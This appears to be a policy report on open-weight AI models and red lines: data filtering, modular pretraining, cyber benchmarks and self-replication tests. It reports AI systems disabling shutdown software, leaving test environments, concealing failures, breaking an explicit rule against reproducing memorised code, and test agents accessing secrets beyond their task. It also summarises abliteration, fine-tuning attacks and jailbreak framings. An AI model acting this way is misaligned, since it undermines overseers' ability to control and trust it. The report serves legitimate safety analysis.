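The team then attacked its own models by fine-tuning them on 305 million tokens of text about the missing subject, over roughly 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted throughout, lasting more than ten times as long as the best safeguards that developers add after training. Fine-tuning on encyclopedia articles had undone circuit breaking, but it did not change the filtered models' scores on the threat questions.

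O'Brien and colleagues do not regard 10,000 training steps as a large barrier in itself. Their attack took 17 hours on two high-end chips, which would cost about 100 dollars if each chip rents for three dollars an hour. Anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands. They think good training text is scarcer than computing power. The test and its accompanying documents cost more than 200,000 dollars to make, and a collection of truly dangerous material could be harder to assemble because it requires willing experts.

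The difficulty of teaching a filtered model the missing material reduces the number of people who can make a copy that crosses a red line, but it offers little protection once someone has made one and given it away. Someone with the expertise to write accurate training material on biological weapons also needs the model's help less than most people do. These are good reasons to think that filtering prevents some misuse, but they don't guarantee that it will.

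The experiment has other limits. The models were small, could not hold a conversation, and were weaker than other open-weight models of their size. The researchers also point out that their attacks show only the minimum an attacker could achieve.

### What later work found

A filter that accepts or rejects whole documents can miss a dangerous paragraph in an otherwise harmless article. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, recall an early language model that learned some basic French from phrases scattered through English web pages. Their filter marks individual tokens, and training skips the marked ones while using the rest of the document.

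They tested it by trying to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology, because their models, the largest of which had 1.8 billion weights, were too small to show real ability with weapons. After token filtering, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Filtering whole documents was much less effective, and the equivalent figure was about one thirtieth. The token-filtered model scored around chance on medical exam questions and showed no noticeable loss in other subjects. It also learned to refuse medical questions better than an unfiltered model did, which partly answers the worry that a model must understand a danger to refuse requests about it.

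Casper and colleagues report at least one failure, in which a form of filtering used on OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models later proved ineffective. It is hard to tell why, because developers rarely publish how much text they removed or how they chose it. A filter must also handle images and many languages, and a developer may not discover that the filter missed something until the end of a long and expensive training run. Casper and colleagues add that nobody can yet predict which abilities a model will acquire from text that looks harmless.

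### Information supplied by the user

Filtering training data limits what a model learns, but a user can still supply the missing information in a document. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the summaries of biology papers and asked filtered models each one with and without the summary. The models answered well when given the summary. An AI agent with a search tool could fetch such papers itself.

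This is less damaging than it appears, because the researchers designed the questions so that a layperson could answer them easily with the summary at hand. The test therefore mostly measured reading comprehension, and someone who can find the right paper can also read it without a model. Building a weapon involves problems that no single paper answers, and a model's own understanding of the subject may matter more for those. Human experts search the literature better than novices do, and models that know a subject could well search better than models that don't, but Casper and colleagues know of no direct test on large models.

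Circuit breaking helped with this problem, as models that had it did badly on the questions even when the answer was supplied. Combining it with filtering gave the best protection overall. But when the researchers both fine-tuned the models and supplied the summaries, all of the defences failed. For this reason, Concordia AI and Z.ai advise developers not to rely on filtering alone, though they rank it among the most durable defences available.

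### Modules that a developer can remove

Filtering training data also deprives legitimate users of knowledge they need. A vaccine researcher, for example, needs much of the virology that a developer would want to withhold from everyone else. A company could train one model with the virology and another without it, but training a leading model twice is extremely expensive.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes how to get two versions of a model, one with sensitive knowledge and one without it, from a single training run. Researchers at the company AE Studio, working with Anthropic, add a small block of weights to each layer for every sensitive subject. When the training text concerns virology, they always update the virology blocks but update the shared weights only some of the time. Knowledge specific to virology therefore collects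 mainly in the virology blocks. The developer could later delete those blocks, publish the remaining weights, and keep the complete model on its servers for vetted scientists.

The main experiment used a model with 800 million weights and covered four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and an uncommon programming language. Deleting a subject's blocks worked about as well as never training on that subject, and general performance stayed close to that of an ordinary model. The four sets of blocks can be kept or deleted in 16 combinations, each of which would otherwise need its own training run.

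The researchers express performance as a compute ratio:

compute ratio = training steps after which an ordinary model predicted the text equally well ÷ all of the ordinary model's training steps

A ratio of 1 means the model predicts text on a subject as well as the ordinary model. A ratio of 0.6 means it predicts that text as well as the ordinary model did after 60% of its training.

Labels made a large difference. When the researchers hid the subject labels on half of the training data, filtering left a ratio of 0.85 on the removed subjects, because the unlabelled virology text still went into training. The modular method left a ratio of 0.60. Once its virology blocks had begun to specialise, they apparently absorbed much of the knowledge in the unlabelled virology text. This is an advantage, since no developer has perfect labels for a large part of the internet. Still, a model with a ratio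 of 0.60 is far from ignorant of the removed subjects, even if part of the score reflects general skill with language.

The attack on these models was also mild. It used about half a million tokens, roughly one six-hundredth of what O'Brien and colleagues used. Roland and colleagues expect that a larger attack would recover part of the missing ability, even in filtered models. They do not know whether the separation would survive the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions. According to their summary, Anthropic has not applied the method to its production models.

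The method worked in models of up to 5 billion weights, and larger models fell further behind ordinary models of the same size on the removed subject. Rathi and Radford found the same trend for filtering. This is encouraging, but both comparisons are between models of the same size. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that, in absolute terms, the larger models were still better at the removed subjects than the smaller ones. A red line on weapons concerns how much help a person gets, so a very large filtered model could in principle cross it even if it is much worse at biology than an unfiltered model of the same size.

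### Encrypted weights

A developer could also leave the dangerous abilities in place and publish the weights in encrypted form. One version ties the model to secure chips that decrypt it only for authorised users. Another uses homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with the encrypted weights without decrypting them. Only the developer can convert requests into the form that the encrypted model accepts, so the developer can refuse them.

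No one has demonstrated either version at the scale of a leading model, so there is no record of an attack breaking one. Casper and colleagues write that existing homomorphic encryption systems can handle models with tens of millions of weights. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b has thousands of times as many. Tying a model to secure chips requires specialised hardware that smaller organisations may not be able to afford, and one leak of the decrypted weights would end the protection. Developers could also publish most of a model and keep a few layers on their own servers, but in small models attackers can easily reconstruct the missing layers.

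Even a perfect version would avoid the problem by giving up openness, because someone who needs the developer's permission for every use can't freely change the model, study it or run it offline. Casper and colleagues therefore treat these methods as possible intermediate stages before a full release, useful at best in niche applications.

### Which red lines filtering could serve

Knowledge about biological weapons is a good target for filtering because it consists of precise facts that appear in a small share of documents. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that this is why filtering worked for them when it had failed for others. Earlier teams had filtered out toxic text, and some of the resulting models were easier to manipulate than unfiltered ones. A model can be offensive without specialised facts, so removing a small set of documents would not prevent it. Bengio and colleagues also consider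 filtering more promising for preventing help with weapons than for preventing offensive text.

Chemical and nuclear weapons probably resemble biological ones in this respect. Roland and colleagues cite separate work at Anthropic, where researchers filtered out information on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and found the method highly effective. Filtering also makes the published model less useful to doctors and scientists in neighbouring fields, and a better filter can reduce this loss but not eliminate it.

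Knowledge of cyberattacks is harder to filter out of training data. An engineer has to understand how a flaw could be exploited in order to repair it, and models learn this from the same code and discussions that teach them to write software. A developer could remove hacking tutorials and malicious code, but a model that remains an excellent programmer may work out much of what was removed. Removing enough programming material to prevent this would destroy much of what customers pay for. Bengio and colleagues use this example to illustrate the conflict between safety and commercial value.

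The modular experiment included cybersecurity as one of its four subjects, but it does not show whether the model became any worse at finding a flaw in a real program. The researchers trained the cybersecurity blocks on academic papers about security and measured how well the model predicted such papers. The shared weights still learned from a large collection of ordinary code. Roland and colleagues warn that it may be impossible to separate abilities cleanly when they overlap this much.

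Self-replication is an even worse fit for data filtering. To copy itself to another machine, a model has to gain access to a computer, transfer some large files, start a program and keep trying when a step fails. System administrators do all of this every week, and companies sell AI agents because they can carry out long tasks of this kind, so there is no separate literature on self-replication to leave out of the training data. Deleting every story about machines that escape from their makers might make the model less inclined to copy itself unprompted, but it could still do so for a user who asked.

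## How close are released models to each red line today?

A modified copy that no longer refuses is only as dangerous as the original model's capabilities allow. Released models have come closest to the red line on cyberattacks. By September 2026, one of them could build working attacks on known software flaws about as often as a hosted model that Anthropic had withheld from the general public in April. The evidence on biological weapons is thinner and partly out of date. Released models have copied themselves in tests, but only when people told them to and they faced few obstacles.

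### Cyberattacks: a lag of months

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how far open-weight models lag behind hosted ones by the time between an open-weight model's release and that of the earlier hosted model it matches. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put this lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. The new figure is based on tests of two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 from Z.ai and V4-Pro from DeepSeek.

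The institute first gave the models 70 separate tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking into a website. Eighteen suit someone with a technical background and little security experience, while eight call for ten or more years in the field. The models had five attempts at each task. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, the best hosted models of February. V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which came out five months earlier.

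A longer test, "The Last Ones", simulates a company network of about 20 computers. The attack has 32 steps that build on each other, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, which put it level with Opus 4.5 from November 2025. AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks. It is also hard to tell whether a model stalls because it lacks a particular hacking skill or because it loses track of a long task.

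Released models were also cheaper. At list prices, a full-length run on the simulated network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 runs with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus, though the extra runs would help little if the model got stuck at the same step every time.

A lag in months doesn't measure the gap in ability. In April 2026, the hosted models Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen since it began testing in 2023. AISI would not predict whether released models would make similar jumps.

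The US government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also found that GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 in hacking ability, a lag of four months. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) relied partly on ExploitBench, a public test that later studies of released models also used. An exploit is code that takes advantage of a software flaw. ExploitBench uses 41 real flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs programs in web pages. For each flaw, the model gets a vulnerable version of V8 and the patch that fixed it, then tries to build the most powerful exploit it can. The model earns flags for each level it reaches, from crashing the software up to arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. GLM-5.2 captured 21.4% of the flags, compared with 40.7% for GPT-5.5 and 57.2% for Mythos Preview.

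CAISI also tested GLM-5.2's refusals. The model declined most of 30 openly malicious requests, but it never refused any of ten ExploitBench tasks, which ask for an exploit without stating a malicious purpose. An attacker wouldn't have needed a modified copy for this kind of work.

### Kimi K3 and the simulated company

In July the British and American institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, Moonshot's latest model, shortly before the company was due to publish the weights. UK AISI and CAISI (2026) found it better than GLM-5.2 but well behind the best hosted models. It did not achieve arbitrary code execution on any of the 41 ExploitBench tasks, while the most capable hosted models did so on an average of 20. The testers had switched off the hosted models' filters, so the test compared abilities rather than safeguards.

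Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average on the simulated company network, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the most capable American models. It completed all 32 steps in one attempt out of ten, while the two most reliable hosted models did so in six and seven attempts out of ten.

A success rate of one in ten may be good enough for an attacker, who can try again. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 can autonomously attack small, weakly defended company networks if someone directs it and gives it a first foothold. They noted that the exercise was easier than a real attack because nobody was defending the network, the model was not penalised for setting off alarms, and the designers had deliberately left a path to the goal. The results were preliminary, and the institutes based their estimate of Kimi K3's overall hacking ability solely on its ExploitBench score.

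*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, cited Kimi K3's zero out of 41 as a sign that people may be more alarmed about released models than the threat warrants. That was a fair reading of Kimi K3's result, but GLM-5.3, the Z.ai model the article was about, soon made it seem out of date.

### GLM-5.3, measured by its maker and by a competitor

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026 but held back the weights for about two weeks to do safety work. The company built the model by training GLM-5.2 further in a larger and more varied set of simulated workplaces. Some of this training rewarded the model for finding security flaws.

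Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3's ExploitBench score rose from 24.4% to 54.4%. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find flaws in source code and confirm that they are real, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% and Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5 scored 83.8%. Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that nobody had independently verified these results. They also reported that GLM-5.3 did much worse than Mythos 5 on a timed test, completing 130 attack-development tasks in six hours while Mythos 5 completed 247.

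GLM-5.3 was about as good as Mythos 5 at finding flaws but clearly worse at turning them into attacks. The second ability matters more for the red line because a working exploit is most of what an attacker needs, whereas a person who finds a flaw can repair or report it.

The size of the jump also matters for older releases, because Z.ai started from a model whose weights were already public and more than doubled its ExploitBench score in about two months with further training alone. Few groups have Z.ai's skill or computing power, but a worst-case evaluation has to allow for this kind of improvement.

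Anthropic, which sells hosted models that compete with Z.ai's, published its own tests of GLM-5.3 on 29 September. It was also preparing to go public and calling for regulation at the time, as Tom's Hardware pointed out in *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) compared the model with Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had given only to selected defenders in April. They concluded that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, can build complete exploits without human help.

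Their ExploitBench figures appear in Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*. GLM-5.3 produced a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56 of 410, or 12.2% and 13.7%. That gap is too small to mean much. If every attempt were independent, the standard error of the difference would be

√(2 × 0.129 × 0.871 ÷ 410) ≈ 0.023,

or 2.3 percentage points, which is more than the observed gap of 1.5. (Repeated attempts at the same flaw are not independent, so this is only a rough guide.) Kimi K3 and DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash produced none.

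On a second benchmark, which Anthropic built from open-source projects, GLM-5.3 took full control of the program's execution in 4 of 100 tasks and Mythos Preview in 6. GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 had no successes. The numbers are small, but they are consistent with the same pattern of a newer model occasionally succeeding at something its predecessor could not do.

Most of the published ExploitBench scores use the same scale, the share of flags captured:

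| Model | Released in 2026 | Weights | Score | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | June | Open | 21.4% | CAISI |
| Kimi K3 | July | Open | 32% | UK AISI / CAISI |
| GPT-5.5 | April | Hosted | 40.7% | CAISI |
| GLM-5.3 | August | Open | 54.4% | Z.ai |
| Mythos Preview | April | Hosted | 57.2% | CAISI |
| Mythos 5 | June | Hosted | 78.0% | Z.ai |

Z.ai and Anthropic agree that GLM-5.3 is close to Mythos Preview, but both companies gain if people think the model is powerful. Z.ai wants customers, and Anthropic wants the public to take the risk of open weights seriously. Better evidence comes from CAISI, which assessed the model separately on 17 September. It called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cybersecurity so far and put it about four months behind the leading American models. CAISI belongs to a government that regards China as a rival in AI, but its estimate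 is no more alarming than the one AISI had made for GLM-5.2.

### Tests that point lower

Irregular, which tests the security of AI models, got less impressive results. GLM-5.3 completed 3 of its 13 simulated multi-stage attacks at least once, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. That was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 10 in a separate assessment, although the tests were not identical. GLM-5.3 refused none of the offensive tasks, and in the attacks that worked, it moved between several machines, set up new connections and repaired its own tools.

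Irregular had run similar tests on earlier released models. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that GLM-5.2 often completed the first stage of an attack but solved none of the challenges in one suite. Kimi K3 kept track of credentials and several systems at once and recovered from setbacks. On a harder set of problems, it made progress but had no verified solutions.

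Some of GLM-5.3's apparent skill may come from memory. Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests* reports that, in a test of finding flaws in open-source code, the model had reconstructed code from memory in roughly 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. A model that remembers a well-known program and its repaired flaws will score well even if it can't find new ones. The same doubt applies to ExploitBench, whose flaws are already public, though a model that can use public flaws to attack unpatched computers is still dangerous.

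Anthropic's researchers also worked with GLM-5.3 to look for flaws that nobody had reported, which the model could not have recalled from memory. In one session it found several in a browser's JavaScript engine and chained them into an exploit that could read any file on a computer whose user opened a malicious web page. The researchers also had the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash build an attack on Chrome from two known flaws. This took 20 minutes of human attention and eight hours of the model's time, and cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices. Skilled people took part in these sessions, so the results are better evidence of what an expert can do with the models than of what the models can do alone.

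### A modified GLM-5.3

The argument that publishing a model's weights defeats a red line assumes that the model stays competent after someone removes its refusals, a claim that had rather weak support. Anthropic's report has the most direct evidence so far for a leading model. The company modified GLM-5.3 by abliteration, which finds the internal pattern associated with refusing and suppresses it in the weights.

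The work took about 2,200 hours of chip time and cost about $4,400, according to ITmedia's *「AIで攻撃」が現実味を増す中で 「GLM-5.3」が示したオープンウエートモデルの危うさ*. Afterwards the model refused only about 3%, 2% and 12% of the requests in three public collections of harmful prompts. It did as well as the original on science tests and lost only a few percent on some of the cyber tests. One toolmaker claims that his users' models average 3,700 downloads. If that many people used such a copy, the cost would be about $1.20 each.

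Attackers often wouldn't need to modify GLM-5.3. Anthropic's testers got the unmodified model to take part in harmful work in 64% of trials by presenting the work as a fictional security exercise, and in 92% by writing part of the model's reasoning for it. The modified copy took part in 100% of trials. ITmedia cautions that these percentages come from different conditions, so they don't mean that every safeguard fails every time. Anthropic says the same techniques did not work on Claude with its safeguards on.

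Running GLM-5.3 is harder than modifying it. Its 753 billion weights take up about 750 gigabytes at one byte each, so it needs several of the most expensive AI chips. It is too large for home computers, but people can run it on rented servers.

Attackers have already used released models. In October 2026 the security company CrowdStrike described attacks in 14 countries made with a DeepSeek model. DeepSeek's models did worse than Z.ai's in the cyber tests above, so attackers evidently don't wait for the best model. The Beijing line on cyberattacks concerns how much of the work a model did by itself and how serious the losses were, and we can't tell either from the number of countries. Defenders use released models too. Hugging Face said that it used GLM-5.2 against the OpenAI agents that broke into its systems in July.

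### Weapons: good at exams, untested at the bench

AISI warns, with good reason, that its cyber results allow no inferences about other abilities. Testers can let a model attack a simulated network and see whether it succeeds, but they have to use substitute tests for biological weapons because it would be unethical to let a model help build one.

One substitute measure is whether the model answers at all. When CAISI asked GLM-5.2 sensitive biological questions, it answered more of them, and in more detail, than the American models did, though it answered fewer than other Chinese models. Common tricks for getting around refusals often made its answers less detailed. CAISI scored whether the model complied and how much detail it gave, but did not check whether the answers were correct. For an open-weight model, whether it complies matters much less than whether it has useful knowledge to give,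 because a modified copy will answer anyway.

Another substitute is general scientific knowledge. On a set of graduate-level questions in physics, chemistry and biology, CAISI measured 91.4% for GLM-5.2, 92.9% for Mythos Preview and 95.5% for GPT-5.5. On questions at the level of the international science olympiads, they scored 74.5%, 83.0% and 79.0%, respectively. The gap between released and hosted models is much smaller here than on ExploitBench, partly because scores on the graduate-level test are already near the maximum. The result also suggests that a red line on knowledge gives defenders less of a head start than one on hacking skill, particularly as abliteration left GLM-5.3's science scores intact.

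A randomised trial by Hong and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, is especially valuable because it tested how well people did laboratory work with AI, rather than how well AI models answered written questions. In the summer of 2025, they randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work either with AI models or with the internet alone. The participants attempted tasks that together resemble the process of producing a virus from its genetic material. The core sequence was completed by 5.2% of those with AI (about four people) and 6.6% of those without it (about five).

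The trial is somewhat reassuring, but less so than its headline result suggests. Because hardly anyone in either group finished, it could detect only a very large effect. The group with AI did somewhat better on four of the five tasks. In cell culture, for example, 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI could therefore have slightly reduced the chance of success, had no effect or more than doubled it.

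The models in the trial are also old now. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 about equal in overall ability to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, months after the trial ended. So GLM-5.2, a free download in June 2026, was probably more capable than the models the participants used. The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not give novices the skills of a virologist, but it doesn't put an upper limit on how much today's released models could help. The participants were also beginners, and someone with partial training might gain more from help with the difficult steps.

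### Self-replication, where no one need intend harm

With weapons and most cyberattacks, a person seeks a model's help to do something forbidden, but a system could cross the red line on self-replication without anyone wanting it to. Suppose a company asks an AI agent to keep a service running over the weekend, and the agent finds that its server is about to shut down. Copying itself to another machine would be a sensible way to finish the job, and it could happen without anyone removing a safeguard or asking for anything improper.

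For the weapons line, a tester can assume the intention and measure the ability. Self-replication requires both the ability of a model to copy itself and some tendency to do it unasked, but most tests measure only the ability.

AISI divided the ability to self-replicate into parts in *RepliBench* (Black and colleagues, 2025). A model would have to obtain money, computing power and its own weights, start a copy on another computer, and keep that copy running. The researchers built 86 tasks in 20 groups from these parts. When allowed ten attempts at a task, the best of the five models tested, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, passed more than half the time in 15 of the groups, and in 9 when the researchers used only the hardest versions. The models could rent servers and write programs that spread themselves, but they had trouble with cloud providers' identity checks and with setting up copies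 that would last.

The institute cautioned that none of these models posed a credible threat of self-replication at the time. Passing separate tasks is easier than linking them, and the models were following instructions. But the results date from early 2025, and GLM-5.2 now performs like Anthropic models from well after that on long hacking tasks that require similar skills. A released model would presumably pass more of the tests today, though hacking scores are only indirect evidence for that.

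Publishing a model's weights also removes one obstacle to the model copying itself. An open-weight model can download its weights from a public website, whereas a hosted model has to get them out of servers that its developer guards. Getting hardware is still difficult, because a copy of GLM-5.3 needs as many expensive chips as the original.

Released models have been able to copy themselves for some time when hardware and security are not obstacles. Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai gave two open-weight models, from Meta and Alibaba, the tools to run commands on a computer and told them to replicate. Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, reported that Meta's model produced a separate working copy in 50% of trials and Alibaba's in 90%. The title somewhat overstates the result. The models had access to their own files and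 nothing prevented the copying, so the experiment mainly showed that a model can copy some files and start a program. The Beijing statement also permits copying when humans approve and assist, and here humans had ordered it.

Evidence about tendency is more scattered. Reports from 2026 describe Kimi K3 leaving its test environment and a DeepSeek model disabling shutdown software. Leaving a test environment could be a first step towards self-replication, though neither act is self-replication itself. Disabling shutdown software is more relevant to the Global Call's example that people must always be able to switch a system off. In September, Reuters identified at least 20 studies and evaluations in which agents running on Chinese models deceived people, concealed failures or tried to get around restrictions, according to The Straits Times. Reuters found no evidence that any of them had independently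 escaped their operators' control. A model could leave its test environment without escaping that control if the people running it could still stop it.

Irregular's tests of GLM-5.3 give a milder example of the same thing. The testers explicitly told the model not to reproduce code from memory, but it repeatedly did so because that produced correct answers. No user had asked it to break the rule. Irregular warns that training could reinforce the habit if developers reward correct answers obtained this way. A model that treats a restriction as an obstacle to its task might also copy itself to keep a service running over a weekend.

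### Does open release make loss of control likelier?

Loss of control, where an AI system acts outside anyone's effective direction, is the danger behind the red lines on self-replication and shutdown. Concordia AI and Z.ai leave it out of the risks they discuss in the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* because they see "no substantial evidence" that open release makes it worse than hosted release does. They promise to add it if such evidence appears, and they still adopt red lines on loss of control from an earlier framework for AI in general.

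Their position has some merit. Publishing a model's weights does not increase its tendency to escape, and the most capable models, which would presumably be the hardest to control, are hosted. Open weights also let outside researchers look inside a model for signs of deception, which they can't do through an app. If such research improves control over all models, open release could reduce the danger.

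The opposing case is mostly about what happens after something goes wrong. A developer can take a hosted model offline if it is found to copy itself under certain conditions, but a released model with the same flaw would keep running wherever people had installed it. Concordia AI and Z.ai describe this problem themselves, under the heading of accidents. They write that flaws in a popular open model, including the ability to "game post-deployment monitoring", spread to the many products built on it. Models that behave differently when watched are also a standard worry in discussions of loss of control, so the boundary Concordia AI and Z.ai draw between accidents and loss of control is not very firm.

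Open release also lets more people decide how much freedom an agent gets. Most will be careful, or will have no use for an agent that runs unattended for weeks. A few will connect a model to a bank account and a cloud provider out of curiosity. People can do the same with a hosted model, but its provider has a chance to notice.

The dispute is largely about who bears the burden of proof. "No substantial evidence" accurately describes the public record, which contains no confirmed case of a released model escaping human control. But a developer probably wouldn't hear about a copy replicating on private servers, so the lack of reports is weaker evidence for released models than for hosted ones. Z.ai, which publishes its weights, also has a commercial interest in the answer. It is reasonable to think that open release would make an incident harder to detect and end, though none of this shows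 that it makes loss of control more likely.

### What the tests support for each line

Released models are close to the cyber red line, and may already be over it, under the Beijing wording, which limits what a system is able to do. Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a small company from an initial foothold, and GLM-5.3 is a stronger model. The remaining doubt is whether released models could do the same against well-defended targets, because none of the simulated networks had active defences. Even if the lag AISI estimated between released and hosted models stays constant, a released model should reach the level of today's hosted ones within about half a year.

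The tests do not support a confident answer on whether released models are close to the red line for biological weapons. Released models have most of the textbook knowledge of hosted ones and will share it once modified. The only randomised laboratory evidence showed that novices benefited little from using AI models, but a freely downloadable model has since overtaken the ones they used. None of these tests covered chemical or nuclear weapons.

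Released models can copy themselves and have access to the weights they need to do so. The tests give no good reason to believe that a model could acquire hardware, pass identity checks and keep running for long without human help, and there is little evidence that any model would attempt this unprompted during ordinary work.

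## Do closed models keep red lines any better?

Closed models, which developers host while keeping the weights private, keep red lines better than open-weight models, though by less than one might expect. Users have got closed models to do forbidden work, and in 2026 test agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta broke into real companies' systems. The developers could then stop the agents and retrain or withdraw the models, which nobody can do with every copy of an open-weight model. But most of these break-ins emerged only weeks or months later, and the public mostly had to rely on the developers to admit them.

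### The case against singling out open models

Gomes (2026) argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that limits on publishing model weights do not achieve their purpose. Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, accepts that fine-tuning on a few dozen examples can remove a published model's refusals. He points out that companies also sell fine-tuning for hosted models, so limiting publication does not remove this weakness. He also expects people who lose access to open weights, many of them in countries that cannot train their own models, to turn to unaudited channels.

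His evidence for this second claim is indirect. He cites a smuggling network that moved at least $160 million worth of export-controlled AI chips, and a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% of whom knew or suspected that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. Both show that people evade restrictions, but the first is about hardware and the second is about office workers, so we can't infer from them how many people would find a dangerous model if its developer had never published it.

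MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, starts from the same weakness but reaches a very different conclusion. Writing in Tech Policy Press, he criticises the US government's voluntary safety reviews, which apparently leave out open-weight models. Some people defend the exemption by saying it is pointless to test safeguards that anyone can remove. MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, replies that people can also strip the safeguards from hosted models, and that this is no reason to do without safeguards. He wants both kinds of model to face the same reviews and any that fail to be banned.

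Hosted models fail too, which could be a reason to leave open models alone or to regulate all models more strictly. To choose between these, we need to know whether hosted and open models fail in similar ways, and that depends on how a hosted model's safeguards fail.

### Misuse through the front door

In the simplest failure, a user persuades a hosted model to do something it should refuse. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believes was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 institutions, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. According to Blaze Media's *'Unprecedented': AI company documents startling discovery after thwarting 'sophisticated' cyberattack*, Claude carried out 80–90% of the tactical work, and some of the attacks succeeded. People still directed the campaign, and they had to check Claude's results because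 it sometimes made things up.

These were real organisations, unlike the simulated networks in most tests of released models, so hosting doesn't seem to have kept the line on cyberattacks intact. It did help Anthropic discover the attacks, because the attackers' requests went through its servers, and its staff noticed suspicious activity and investigated. When attackers used a DeepSeek model in 14 countries, an outside security company, CrowdStrike, described the campaign. An outside company can study what attackers leave behind but can't close their accounts with the model.

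The same fine-tuning experiment can support both Gomes's argument and the reply to it. He cites work from 2024 in which Qi and colleagues used OpenAI's own fine-tuning service to undo the refusals of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a hosted model. This took ten examples and cost less than 20 cents, so keeping the weights private did not make the refusals expensive to remove. The attack also worked on Llama 2, whose weights Meta had published.

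The model produced by the attack stayed on OpenAI's servers, however. A provider can inspect the examples that a customer uploads, test the fine-tuned model before the customer can use it, run filters around it and delete it. Inspecting the examples is probably the weakest of these checks, since even harmless examples can weaken refusals. A provider can also decline to offer fine-tuning for its most capable models. Gomes is right that refusals are fragile in both kinds of model, but he treats this as the core of the problem, and the other safeguards matter at least as much. The experiment is also old, so it doesn't show how well today's fine-tuning services screen their customers.

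Gomes's own remedy is to move control into the chips. New AI chips would keep signed records of large training runs and check in regularly with a licensing authority. The most capable models would run only in approved installations, which would prevent unauthorised copies. Gomes says these rules would not restrict how people deploy models. But nobody could freely download and run a model tied to approved installations, so for the most capable models his plan comes close to the restriction he argues against. He also acknowledges that existing chips would keep working for years outside any such system.

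### Theft and imitation

If someone steals a hosted model's weights, its safeguards become as vulnerable as those of an open-weight model. The nearest known case in 2026 came in April, when Anthropic investigated a report that a small group from a private online forum had got access to Mythos Preview, which the company had limited to about 40 large technology firms. The group reportedly got in through a system meant for Anthropic's outside vendors, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic probes unauthorized access to its advanced Mythos AI model*. They could use the model but, as far as the report goes, did not have its weights, so Anthropic could still shut them out.

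A closed model's weights may not be safe from a capable thief. In July OpenAI's own test agents gained administrator access to part of its cloud systems and could read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The agents were trying to pass a test, but a foreign intelligence service with the same access would probably have looked for the weights.

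Even so, theft usually gives fewer people access to the weights than publication does. A state that steals a model gains little by sharing it with rivals, though a criminal might sell it, and any thief could leak it. If a red line exists mainly to keep small groups and individuals from getting help with weapons, theft by a state undermines it less than publication does.

Distillation can transfer some of a hosted model's skill to another model without a break-in. A developer sends large numbers of questions to someone else's model, trains its own model on the answers, and can then publish the new model's weights. The hosted model keeps its safeguards, but the new model never had its filters and refuses only as much as its own developer wants it to. MacCarthy's description of distillation as a way to remove the safeguards from a hosted model is therefore not quite accurate.

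Anthropic has called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, and some US officials have suggested export controls in response. How much Chinese open-weight models owe to distillation is disputed and hard for outsiders to measure. Distillation probably affects some red lines more than others. A hosted model that refuses questions about biological weapons gives developers who copy it few answers to train on. But it answers many programming questions, and programming skill is much of what a cyberattack requires.

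A provider can look for and close accounts that send suspicious numbers of questions, but it may have little legal recourse. In *Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), the law firm Mishcon de Reya considers breach of contract the best legal argument in most cases, but terms of service do not bind people who never agreed to them. The firm concludes that keeping weights closed may gain time without changing the long-term outcome.

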